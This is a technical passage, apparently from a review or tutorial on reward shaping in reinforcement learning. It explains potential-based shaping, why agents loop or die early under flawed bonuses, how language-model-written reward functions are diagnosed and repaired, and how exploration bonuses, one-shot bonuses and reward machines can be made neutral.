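| Episode in the failed runs | Total without discounting | Approximate total with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Times out in a loop | 2.51 to 2.77 | 0.97 |
| Reaches the goal | 2.11 to 2.14 | 1.78, if it takes 20 steps |

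The discounted shaping total is close to 1 whether the agent loops or finishes, as with the straight-line potential, but only an agent that finishes gets the goal reward. Without discounting, the small shaping rewards for being far from the goal add up over 324 steps and make looping appear better.

By the discounted comparison, the failure came from training, not the shaping term. Removing the term would still have seemed to show that it was the cause, because none of the ten agents trained without shaping failed in this way. The term may have contributed to the failure by disturbing learning, without making loops optimal. With only ten runs in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. If shaping made no difference, all three failures among the 20 agents would still fall in the shaped group about one time in ten.

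Khabibullaev and Dandekar then tested whether the small positive shaping reward for staying far from the goal caused the loops. They added 1 to the potential of every nonterminal state, which hardly affects how policies compare by discounted return. This turned the reward into a penalty of up to 0.01 per step, but it also gave the last step into the goal a large negative shaping reward.

Changing the potential reversed the order of the undiscounted shaping totals. In the eight runs that learned, timeouts received between −0.61 and −0.85 in shaping reward, and successes between −0.10 and −0.16. But two of the ten runs still never learned, and agents looped about as often as before. The runs reused the same random seeds, and only one seed failed under both potentials. The shaping reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation.

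The cause remains unknown. One possibility is that the agent's value estimates were wrong. Shaping subtracts the potential from the correct estimate for each state, and the potential depends on the agent's position on the map, which a 5×5 view may not reveal. Another is that the training program rescales rewards according to their recent size, which shaping changes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation. Giving the distance to the goal only to the part of the program that estimates value would test the first, and training without rescaling would test the second.

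### Early deaths in the lava

The same potentials led more agents into the lava early in training. Stepping from a state s into lava, a terminal state, gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is never negative because no potential on the grid is above zero. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal receives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

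Dying gives a lower base return and a lower total return than continuing to the goal, although a designer who saw the shaping reward for dying in the records might conclude otherwise. From the halfway point, an agent that continues to the goal also collects shaping rewards with a discounted total of 0.5, spread over several steps, and gets the goal reward as well. An agent early in training that rarely reaches the goal receives the immediate shaping reward for dying much more often than the later ones, which could explain the results.

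| | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early episodes ending in lava, 7×7 view | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| Early episodes ending in lava, 5×5 view | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| Final success, 7×7 view | 76% | 93% | 61% |
| Final success, 5×5 view | 71% | 89% | 71% |

The shortest-path potential produced the best agents in the end, although it looked harmful early in training (the first 500,000 of three million steps), especially with the smaller view. Early deaths would still matter on a physical robot, which may not survive its training.

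The researchers tried lowering the straight-line potential on cells next to the lava, so that the agent would lose reward by approaching it. Learning did not improve, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. The potential-based formula helps explain why. An agent that steps from one of these cells into the lava regains the lost reward, because the shaping reward for entering a terminal state rises by as much as the cell's potential was lowered.

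### Diagnosing rewards written by language models

When a language model writes the reward function, the same program can also ask it for a repair. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python for MiniGrid tasks and trained agents on them with PPO. The functions could use labelled facts such as the agent's position and what it was carrying, and could remember which bonuses they had already paid. The researchers sorted the failures into three categories:

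- **Reward flooding:** Small payments on every step add up and drown out the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each forward step in the 8×8 DoorKey room, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.
- **Misreading the environment:** The function treats action numbers as compass directions, for example, or uses information that the environment doesn't supply.
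- **Weak shaping:** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and hard to tell from a failure of training.

With a complete description of the environment in the prompt, the functions that went into training no longer contained invalid actions or undocumented information.

The repair method starts with a trial of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of them, the program keeps the reward function. Otherwise it applies fixed rules and prompts for a revision, including the code, the results and any warnings from the rules. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

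| Warning | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Possible exploit | Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

The warning about stalled learning could never appear in a trial of 500 episodes.

In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key before opening it. With γ = 0.99, holding the key forever yields a discounted return of about 1. Opening the door ends the per-step reward, so it is worthwhile only if the agent expects at least 0.75 from reaching the goal. A skilled agent might expect that much, but a beginner would not, so the per-step reward could plausibly keep it from learning to open the door.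 The success rate in that trial was 29%. The model removed the reward for holding the key in the first revision, and success rose to 67% and then 78% in later trials. An agent trained on the final version reached 99%.

The table gives average success over ten runs. The hand-written rewards came from the researchers.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt by the model | After repair | Hand-written |
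|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping. A repair loop that only revises a shaping term can't reveal this, so the designer should also train an agent on the base reward alone.

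The diagnoses account for only part of the improvements. When the model received only the trial results and a request for something better, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without saying which one had occurred, raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. The researchers then gave three language models the full description and the list from the start. Across six comparisons, repair changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. A method that generated two functions, kept the better one and revised it twice without any diagnosis did at least as well with the same number of requests and training episodes.

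High reward with low success can mean that an agent is exploiting the reward, but it can also mean that the agent has learned only part of the task. If a function gives 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door, an agent that reliably does both but hasn't yet found the goal receives 1 and triggers a false exploit warning. Scoring a complete attempt would show that finishing the task gives more reward. In a small test with three runs per setting, switching off the exploit warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

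The rule failed on simulated running robots. Running tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the agents earned rewards of around 2,000. The rule warned of an exploit in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that tracks whether returns are rising, which stopped the false warnings but didn't clearly improve the robots' performance.

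They also measured how much of the variation in results came from the reward function and how much from training. They trained agents on five reward functions, using the same five random seeds for each, and compared the 25 results. In the 8×8 DoorKey room, the reward function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. For the one-legged hopper, it accounted for about 7%, although that estimate is very uncertain. Training the hopper on its standard reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 raised its average return from 453 to 882. The original repair method reached only 525 with the same 1,600 episodes.

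## Bonuses that are taken back when progress is undone

If the shaping term appears to be the cause, the most thorough fix is to rewrite it in the potential-based form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so that the agent loses what it gained from progress when it undoes that progress. Most faulty bonuses already imply a potential, because the designer had some idea of which states were promising and rewarded the agent for reaching them. The rewrite assigns each state a number, Φ(s), for how promising it is, and adds the missing penalties for moving back to less promising states.

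### Converting a distance bonus and a room bonus

A designer can convert the one-sided progress bonus in four steps:

1. Express what the bonus rewards as a potential. Here it is Φ = −d, where d is the distance to the goal.
2. Set the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode, including failures.
3. Replace the bonus with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), using the learner's own discount factor. Here this gives d(s) − γd(s′).
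4. Recalculate the loop that used to pay.

The table does this for the earlier loop through points 5, 3, 4 and 2 metres from the goal, with γ = 0.99.

| Step | Old bonus | Converted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m to 3 m | 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 m to 4 m | 0 | −0.96 |
| 4 m to 2 m | 2 | 2.02 |
| 2 m to 5 m | 0 | −2.95 |
| Discounted total | 3.96 | 0.20 |

Repeating the loop forever now earns the agent 5 in shaping reward, down from about 100. Walking straight to the goal or standing still earns the same amount.

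A bonus for entering a region converts to a potential in the same way. If an agent earns 0.5 each time it enters a promising room, the potential is 0.5 inside the room and 0 everywhere else.

| Move | Old bonus | Converted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Stay inside for a step | 0 | −0.005 |
| Leave the room | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent that enters and leaves on the next step gets 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0. Longer visits also total zero, because the small penalties for staying offset the heavier discounting of the penalty for leaving. The earlier four-step loop, which earned more than reaching the goal with a bonus of this size, now earns nothing.

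If the goal is inside the room, the agent also loses 0.5 on the step into the goal, because the goal has a potential of zero. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but a potential larger than the goal reward would make the agent's first success look like a loss. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this by capping the potential. They have a vision-language model compare pairs of images from a robot task, train a network on those comparisons to score images, and map its scores to the range 0 to 0.9. The goal reward is 1, so the total reward for the last step of a successful attempt is always at least 0.1.

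### Potentials that survive the end of the episode

Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, but it can influence where and when the episode ends, so it can affect this total. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends. This step is easy to forget, because a program that calculates Φ from the robot's position will return a number for terminal states too.

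For example, a robot starts 6 metres from a goal that gives a reward of 1, with a pit on the straight line between them, 2 metres short of the goal. The robot moves a metre per step, so it can fall into the pit on step 4 or walk around it and reach the goal on step 10. The potential is 6 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the start, 4 at the pit and 6 at the goal. The discount factor is 0.9.

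| Behaviour | Base return | Total return if endings keep their potential | Total return if endings have zero potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the pit to the goal | 0.39 | 2.48 | 0.39 |
| Walk into the pit | 0 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Wander for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the goal has the highest potential, the pit has a higher return in the middle column because the robot reaches it six steps sooner. Giving both endings the same potential of 6 would make the problem worse by raising the pit's return to 3.94.

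Some researchers deliberately keep a nonzero potential at the end of an attempt. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that with zero potential at the end, every finite attempt that misses the goal has the same return, so an attempt that nearly succeeded scores no better than one that made no progress. Its method keeps the potentials and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. In the example above, that choice would teach the robot to walk into the pit.

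Time limits need a decision, because the right potential for the last state depends on how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off:

- **If the algorithm counts no reward after the limit,** the last potential should be zero. Otherwise the agent earns something for being in a promising state when time runs out, whether or not it finishes.
- **If the algorithm adds an estimate of what would have followed,** the last state should keep its potential. Shaping has already lowered that estimate by Φ(s′), and the γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward makes up for it. Setting the potential to zero would charge the agent twice. With a potential of 4 and γ = 0.9, the learning target would be 3.6 too low.

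### Mismatched discounts and rescaled rewards

The cancellation also fails if the shaping term and the learner use different discount factors. Write γ_F for the one in the shaping term. The discounted shaping total of an endless episode is then

−Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The second part works like an extra reward of (γ_F − γ)Φ on every step. The plain difference in distance described earlier has γ_F = 1, which causes limited distortion. A γ_F below the learner's discount factor can cause much more.

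Suppose a developer raises the learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 but leaves the shaping term at 0.99. A robot 10 metres from its goal, with Φ = −d, receives a shaping reward of 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1 for each step it stands still, for a discounted total of 100 if it never moves. Walking straight to the goal at a metre per step earns about 10.4 in shaping reward, so the reward for reaching the goal must exceed about 90 for walking to be better than standing still. With matching discount factors, both behaviours would earn 10 in shaping reward.

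The shaping term should use the learner's discount factor, even when the task is scored differently. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained agents on a simulated car task whose published score is an undiscounted sum of rewards. Their learning algorithm used a discount factor of 0.99, so they used 0.99 in the shaping term as well.

Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of current training programs that affect whether the guarantee holds. Dividing every reward by one fixed number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running measure of the size of recent rewards. An agent might then earn 0.5 for entering a room while the divisor is 1, and lose only 0.25 for leaving after the divisor has risen to 2. The error should be small if the divisor changes slowly. Subtracting the average reward at every step is riskier, because it adds a constant to each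 step's reward, which can make the agent end the episode sooner or later than it otherwise would.

A potential that changes during training causes a similar mismatch when the algorithm reuses old experience. The stored rewards were calculated with the old potential, so a bonus for making progress may not match the penalty calculated later for undoing it. Müller and Kudenko's program therefore recalculates all stored shaping rewards whenever it retrains the potential.

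### Charging exploration bonuses back later

A bonus for novelty depends on where the agent has already been, so no fixed number for each state can express it. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the method that Forbes and colleagues propose, doesn't require the designer to find a potential. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂, … as usual until the last step of the episode, when it receives the following instead of a bonus:

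−[F₀ ÷ γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁ ÷ γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2} ÷ γ].

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting of later charges, so each charge fully cancels its bonus. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two steps, the charge on the third step is 1.79. Discounted to the start, this is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, which equals the discounted value of the bonuses, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5.

The proof requires that episodes end and that bonuses don't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Under those conditions, at any point in an episode, the deduction still to come for past bonuses is fixed, and any new bonus will be cancelled by an equal deduction, so neither affects which action is best. Most exploration bonuses qualify. Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as an exception, because the bonus for a state depends partly on the actions the agent could take later.

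Taking the bonuses back only at the end of an episode may be an advantage, because an agent that is slow to discover they are worthless will keep following them as hints. But the agent may also learn for a while that states late in an episode are bad, because the deduction comes then. One variant therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which brings the expected final deduction to about zero. Another, part of a broader family called Generalized Reward Matching, takes each bonus back after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

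Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on the 8×8 DoorKey room, with a limit of 640 steps per episode. The agent received α/n for its nth visit to a position in an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that is one step from the goal and has visited its position n times loses 0.005 by waiting a step and gains 0.025/(n + 1), so waiting is a net gain until the fourth visit. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting there is never a net gain.

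| Treatment of the bonus | Steps to goal, weak bonus | Steps to goal, strong bonus | Training steps needed, strong bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | Never learned | – |
| Bonus left as it was | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.1 million |
| Charged back at the end | 37.1 | Never learned | – |
| Charged back at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.3 million |
| Charged back after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.2 million |
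| Charged back after 1 step | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.9 million |

When the bonus was strong, agents that kept it took well over 1.5 times as long to reach the goal as agents that had it taken back within ten steps. The basic version of PBIM failed completely. One reason may be the size of the penalty it applies at the end of an episode. At γ = 0.995, a bonus of 0.025 on the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a penalty of about 0.6 on the last step, and the bonuses from every other step add to that penalty. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

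A second test used a small grid beside a cliff, where agents easily learned the best route without a bonus. In all ten runs, agents with no bonus and agents whose bonus was taken back after one step found the 13-step route. With several of the other converted bonuses, some agents still learned slightly longer routes, although the optimal policy was the same for all of them.

The methods did worse on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where agents rarely earn any points without an exploration bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither PBIM nor the broader family did better than the unconverted bonus. The paper concludes that such methods are effectively unsuitable for long episodes that demand a lot of exploration.

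ADOPS is an alternative that lets the agent keep bonuses unless they would change which action is best. It estimates each action's base return and bonus return separately. If a bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this. It also raises the reward for a best action that would otherwise no longer rank first. ADOPS outperformed the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. However, the proof that it preserves the best action assumes an ideal version that knows the true optimal returns. A real agent has only estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

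### Potentials over what the agent knows

Charging a bonus back at the end of an episode makes little sense if the bonus rewarded the agent for learning something, because the agent still knows it when the next episode begins. Lidayan and colleagues raise this objection to PBIM. They instead define a potential φ(h) over the agent's whole history h since training began, and pay

γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

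on each step. The potential might be the number of different places the agent has ever visited.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the theorem requires that the potential never falls and has an upper limit. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping total is γᴺ times the final potential minus the starting potential, and the agent can influence only the final potential. Because the potential has an upper limit, after some point in training no episode raises it by more than a tiny amount ε. From then on, a policy that is optimal for the total reward falls less than ε short of the best possible base return. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and until then the bonus can still change which policy is best.

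The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If lengths varied and the potential were positive, an agent could gain by finishing early, when γᴺ is larger. In a task with a 200-step limit, Lidayan and colleagues therefore multiply the final potential by γ²⁰⁰⁻ᵗ if the episode ends on step t. This gives the agent the shaping rewards it would have received by learning nothing more until step 200.

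Their clearest experiment uses Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and has to build momentum by rolling back and forth. Each step costs 1. The researchers trained ten agents with each of three shaping terms based on the car's displacement from the valley floor:

| Shaping term | Result |
|---|---|
| Current displacement, paid on every step | Agents explored further at first, then avoided the goal to keep collecting |
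| Current displacement as a potential | Agents kept to the task but learned no faster than without shaping |
| Greatest displacement so far as a potential | Agents reached the goal sooner and kept doing so |

The second version may have failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and each time it does, the agent loses what it earned by climbing. The greatest displacement so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. The car sometimes gets unusually far by luck, however. The researchers therefore smoothed this record, moving it only halfway to each new maximum per step, so that the agent still earned something for getting that far again.

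Lidayan and colleagues also converted a curiosity bonus that had trained an agent to watch a randomly changing screen, as in the maze experiment described earlier. The agent moved among eight states, with the screen near the start and the only base reward at the far end. They replaced the bonus with two potentials: a fixed novelty score for each state, and the best accuracy so far of the agent's predictions on a fixed set of moves. Watching random images can't improve that accuracy for long. Over 20 runs, agents with the converted bonus found the base reward sooner than agents without a bonus, and didn't settle in front of the screen.

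The requirement that the potential never falls doesn't apply to meta-learning, where one program trains another to learn new tasks quickly. Lidayan and colleagues prove that in this setting any potential over the history preserves the best learning method, provided the whole learning process counts as one episode. They tested this on a game in which the learner has ten pulls to find the better of two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. A direct bonus for pulling whichever lever had paid out first trained learners to stay with that lever even when it was the worse one. Using the same quantity as a potential sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

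### What the conversion gives up

A valid potential doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko argue that errors in their vision-language model's judgements only reduce the speed-up and don't risk a worse policy. These errors don't change which policy is optimal, but a limited training run may not reach that policy, as happened with the straight-line potential on the lava grid.

The conversion also removes any lasting preference the designer meant the shaping term to express. Suppose a robot arm loses 0.1 for every jerky step, so it loses 2 over a movement with 20 jerky steps. The designer could convert this penalty into a potential of −0.1 while the arm is moving jerkily and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the arm loses 0.1 when it starts to jerk and gets 0.1 back when it stops jerking. The arm then loses nothing overall by moving jerkily, and if doing so reaches the goal slightly sooner,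 the optimal policy is to jerk.

A designer who cares about smooth movement for its own sake should therefore leave that penalty unconverted and treat it as part of the base reward. Its size then has to reflect how much time or success the designer would give up for smoother movement. If the penalty is too high, it can still make doing nothing the optimal policy.

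## One-shot bonuses, caps and remembering what has been paid

Designers who don't want to take a bonus back can limit how often the agent collects it. The agent receives a one-shot bonus only the first time it meets the condition in an episode, and a capped bonus only a fixed number of times. Either limit removes the endless loop, because once the agent has collected the last bonus, another lap only delays the goal. The agent may still go out of its way to collect the bonuses it can get, and it can only plan sensibly if it knows which ones it has already collected.

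### From an endless loop to a detour

The table shows the best behaviour under different caps for the earlier four-step loop, which pays 0.5 per lap. The goal is worth 10 and is 50 steps away, γ = 0.99, and there is no time limit.

| Payments allowed | Best behaviour | Base return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go straight to the goal | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| 1 | One lap, then the goal | 5.87 | 6.36 |
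| 3 | Three laps, then the goal | 5.42 | 6.82 |
| 10 | Ten laps, then the goal | 4.09 | 8.16 |
| 50 | Fifty laps, then the goal | 0.82 | 11.5 |
| No limit | Loop for ever | 0 | 12.3 |

A one-shot bonus reduces the agent's loss of base return from 100% to 4%. A cap of 50 reduces the loss only to 87%, although the agent still reaches the goal in every episode.

A bonus that lies off the route can cause a longer detour. If the goal is T steps away, d extra steps reduce its value by

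γ^(T−1)R(1 − γ^d).

In the same example, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the goal from 6.11 to 5.00, a loss of about 1.1. Any one-shot bonus with a discounted value above that makes the detour worthwhile. If the agent collects the bonus on the tenth step of the detour, a bonus of 1.22 is enough.

The same detour reduces the agent's return by 1.8 when the agent is one step from the goal, but by only 0.25 when it is 200 steps away. One-shot bonuses, like repeatable ones, therefore distort behaviour most on long tasks. With γ = 1 and no step penalty or time limit, a detour doesn't reduce the return, so any bonus makes it worth taking. Discussing their generated reward functions, Wang and colleagues warn that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which path the agent prefers.

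Bonuses are much safer when the agent has to collect them on every successful route. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering coffee to an office and a one-shot bonus for picking the coffee up. One coffee machine is 5 steps away and 30 steps from the office, and the other is 15 steps away and 10 steps from the office. The trip takes 35 steps using the first machine and 25 using the second, which makes the delivery reward worth 0.75 more after discounting. The robot earns the bonus either way, and getting it ten steps sooner at the first machine adds only about 9% of the bonus's value. The robot would therefore choose the longer trip only if the bonus exceeded 8.2.

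### Milestones on the way to a diamond

Reward schedules for the video game Minecraft mostly follow this rule. In the ObtainDiamond task, an agent has to gather materials and make a series of tools before it can mine a diamond. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes a reward for each next item on the list of required items. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes a later environment, Minecraft Diamond, which has 12 milestones and rewards each item only once per episode. If every log gave a reward, an agent could get more reward by felling trees than by making tools.

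*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports that the ObtainDiamond rewards rise exponentially along the chain. Suppose each item gave twice the reward of the one before. A new item would give more reward than all the earlier ones combined, so the agent would have a strong reason to keep going. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, doubling a reward only makes up for 69 steps of delay, or about three and a half seconds. At γ = 0.999, it makes up for 693 steps, or 35 seconds. If the next item usually takes several minutes to get, later items are still worth less than earlier ones when discounted to the start of the episode.

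### When the agent can't see what it has collected

Limiting bonuses makes the reward depend on the past. If entering a room earns a bonus only the first time, an agent that sees only its current surroundings can't predict whether entering will earn it.

Suppose the agent is at a junction 50 steps from the goal, and a 20-step round trip to a side room earns a one-shot bonus of 3 on its tenth step.

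| Choice at the junction | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 6.11 |
| Visit the room while the bonus is available, then go to the goal | 7.74 |
| Visit the room after collecting the bonus, then go to the goal | 5.00 |

An agent that can see whether it has collected the bonus visits the room once and leaves. An agent that can't see this can't tell the second and third rows apart, so its estimate for visiting the room is an average of the two. If the bonus is still available on half of the visits in its experience, the average is 6.37, which is higher than the 6.11 for the goal, so the agent keeps returning to a room that is often empty. It prefers the room to the goal whenever the bonus is available on more than about 41% of visits.

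The estimate doesn't settle either. An agent that always visits the room keeps returning to the junction without finding a bonus, so its estimate falls until going straight to the goal looks better. Once it goes straight to the goal, every arrival at the junction is the first of the episode, so the bonus is always available and the room looks better again. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, visiting the room about 45% of the time, which gives an expected return of 6.55, compared with 7.74 for an agent that can see the record.

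This mistake is easy to make in code. The generated reward functions that Wang and colleagues tested record the bonuses already given in a variable that resets after each episode. The agent can't see that variable, because it observes only a 7×7 block of nearby cells. Some rewarded events leave a visible trace, such as an open door, but a visit to a room may leave none. A Minecraft inventory is also only a partial record, because it shows what the agent holds now, not what it has already been rewarded for.

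One remedy is to give the agent a memory and let it learn what to remember. A more direct remedy, state augmentation, adds a record of the bonuses already received to the agent's observations. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gives an example, although its record is used for a score rather than a training reward. On every turn, its Minecraft agent receives a list of milestones with the achieved ones ticked off, a count out of 24, and how many of its 36,000 steps remain.

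### Flags, counters and reward machines

The record only has to contain what affects future payments.

| Rule for payment | What the agent needs to see | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot bonuses for n events in any order | A yes-or-no flag for each event | 2ⁿ |
| One-shot bonuses for n events in a fixed order | How many events are complete | n + 1 |
| Up to m payments of one bonus | A counter | m + 1 |
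| Payment only for beating the best distance so far | The best distance so far | One per distance |

The last rule fixes a one-sided progress bonus by rewarding only new records for closeness to the goal. In the earlier loop through points 5, 3, 4 and 2 metres from the goal, the one-sided bonus gave the agent 4 on every lap. Under the new rule, the agent receives 2 for moving from 5 metres to 3, nothing for retreating to 4, and 1 for improving its record from 3 to 2. It receives nothing on later laps. The agent needs to see its record because moving from 4 metres to 3 gives 1 if its record is 4 and nothing if it is already 3.

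Twelve flags have 4,096 possible combinations, but only 13 can occur if the events have to happen in order. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives designers a way to write down only the stages that matter. A reward machine lists the stages and the events that lead from one to another, and the current stage determines which rewards apply. In the paper's example, a robot has to deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations.

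| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward. A designer could add a one-shot bonus by changing the first reward to 0.5. The robot could collect it only once, because no event leads back to the first stage. The robot has to see the current stage as well as its position, since reaching the office gives a reward of 1 in one stage and nothing in the other.

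A reward machine could also fix the gridworld boat race. It would have four stages, one for each arrow, and would reward the boat only for entering the next arrow in order. Stepping off an arrow and back on would earn nothing until the boat had completed the rest of the lap. Reward machines can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of visits to a cell, but a cap needs only a finite count.

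Adding a record also slows learning, because the agent may have to learn the same route again for each stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this repetition by reusing experience. After every action, their program computes what the reward and next stage would have been from each possible stage, then trains the agent on all of these cases. A robot that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there once it has some.

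This was tested on a simulated running robot that had to run back and forth between two points. It earned a reward of 1,000 per lap, and each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Agents that reused experience completed nine laps on average by the end of training. An agent that could see the stage but didn't reuse experience did no better than random after 30 million steps. Seeing the stage makes the reward predictable, but the agent still has to come across the reward.

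A third method trained a separate policy for each change of stage, with a bonus for completing that change. It learned quickly at first but often settled on worse behaviour. In the coffee task, the policy for fetching coffee goes to the nearest machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter. In the running task, the robot reached each point at full speed, overshot it and completed only about six laps. The calculation with two coffee machines assumed that one policy weighs the bonus against the rest of the trip, which these separate policies can't do.

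### Making a one-shot bonus neutral

A flag can also be part of a potential. For example, the state can have a potential of 3 once the agent has collected the bonus and 0 before that, with 0 at the end of the episode as usual. The cancelling form then gives the following rewards to an agent that takes the detour and reaches the goal on step 70.

| Steps | Shaping reward per step | Discounted total |
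|---|---|---|
| 10, when the agent collects the bonus | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| 11 to 69 | −0.03 | −1.21 |
| 70, when the agent reaches the goal | −3 | −1.50 |
| All steps | | 0 |

The small deductions take back part of the bonus, and the last step takes back the rest. The detour is then worth 5.00 and the direct route 6.11, so the optimal agent ignores the room however large the bonus is. With several flags, the potential is the sum of the bonuses collected, and the last step takes back that sum. The agent should still see the flags, because otherwise it can't tell why reaching the goal earns 10 in one episode and 7 in the next.

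Toro Icarte and colleagues generate such a potential automatically. Their program calculates the best return available from each stage as if every event took one step, and uses the negative of that value as the potential. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 before the coffee, −1 after it and 0 at the end. The robot receives 0.09 for each step before it has coffee, nothing on the step that collects it, and 0.1 for each step afterwards.

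Stepping on a decoration ends the episode, so it earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0, as stepping into lava did in the earlier experiments. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't lower the potential of the bad endings, because the guarantee requires all endings to have the same potential. In their gridworlds, adding the shaping reward helped agents that learned a single policy. In a continuous world of moving balls, where agents had to learn ten tasks, it made every method perform worse.

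### Keeping bonuses only when the agent fails

Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, combine a one-shot bonus with a partial settlement. Their agents follow written instructions in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where the base reward comes only when the agent has completed the whole instruction. To put a red ball next to a blue box, for example, the agent first has to go to the ball. ELLA rewards simple steps of this kind in four stages:

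1. Before training, a network learns from examples to recognise when the agent has completed a simple instruction, such as "go to the red ball".
2. During training, the program notes which simple instructions the agent completed in each successful episode and keeps those that successful attempts at the same task have in common. A second network learns from these lists which steps are relevant to which tasks.
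3. The agent receives a bonus λ for completing a relevant step, at most once per step in each episode. Mirchandani and colleagues cite the bicycle that rode in circles as the reason for this cap.
4. If the agent completes the task, the program subtracts all its bonuses from the final reward, adjusted for discounting in the same way as in PBIM.

A successful episode therefore has exactly its base return, so a detour for a bonus gains nothing. Mirchandani and colleagues let failed episodes keep their bonuses because subtracting them would make every failure return zero, which they expected to slow learning. This exception can make it more rewarding for the agent to stop short of the goal. If the task is worth 10 and the agent can complete four steps worth 3 each, then, ignoring discounting, it gets 12 if it completes all four and fails, but only 10 if it succeeds.

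ELLA prevents this by keeping the bonus small. With H steps per episode, a reward r_H for succeeding on the last of them, and n simple instructions, the bonus must satisfy

λ < γᴴr_H ÷ n.

All the bonuses together are then worth less than even the latest possible success. In the one-room task of placing one object next to another, H is 128, n is 36, and success earns between 2 and 20, depending on speed. With γ = 0.99, the formula limits λ to about 0.015, which makes the hint very weak. A designer who knows that an optimal agent always finishes within 20 steps can replace H with 20 and the minimum reward with the reward for finishing at step 20, which raises the limit to about 0.39. The proof that the optimal policies stay the same uses a state that includes the agent's whole history, which the trained agents can approximate with a memory network.

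Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with unshaped training and with an earlier method that rewards behaviour according to how well it seems to match the instruction. They ran each method three times on each task.

| Task | Simple steps rewarded | Effect on learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Put one object next to another, one room | Going to objects | Faster |
| The same, two rooms | Going to objects | Faster, by a larger margin |
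| Unlock a door | Picking up objects | Faster |
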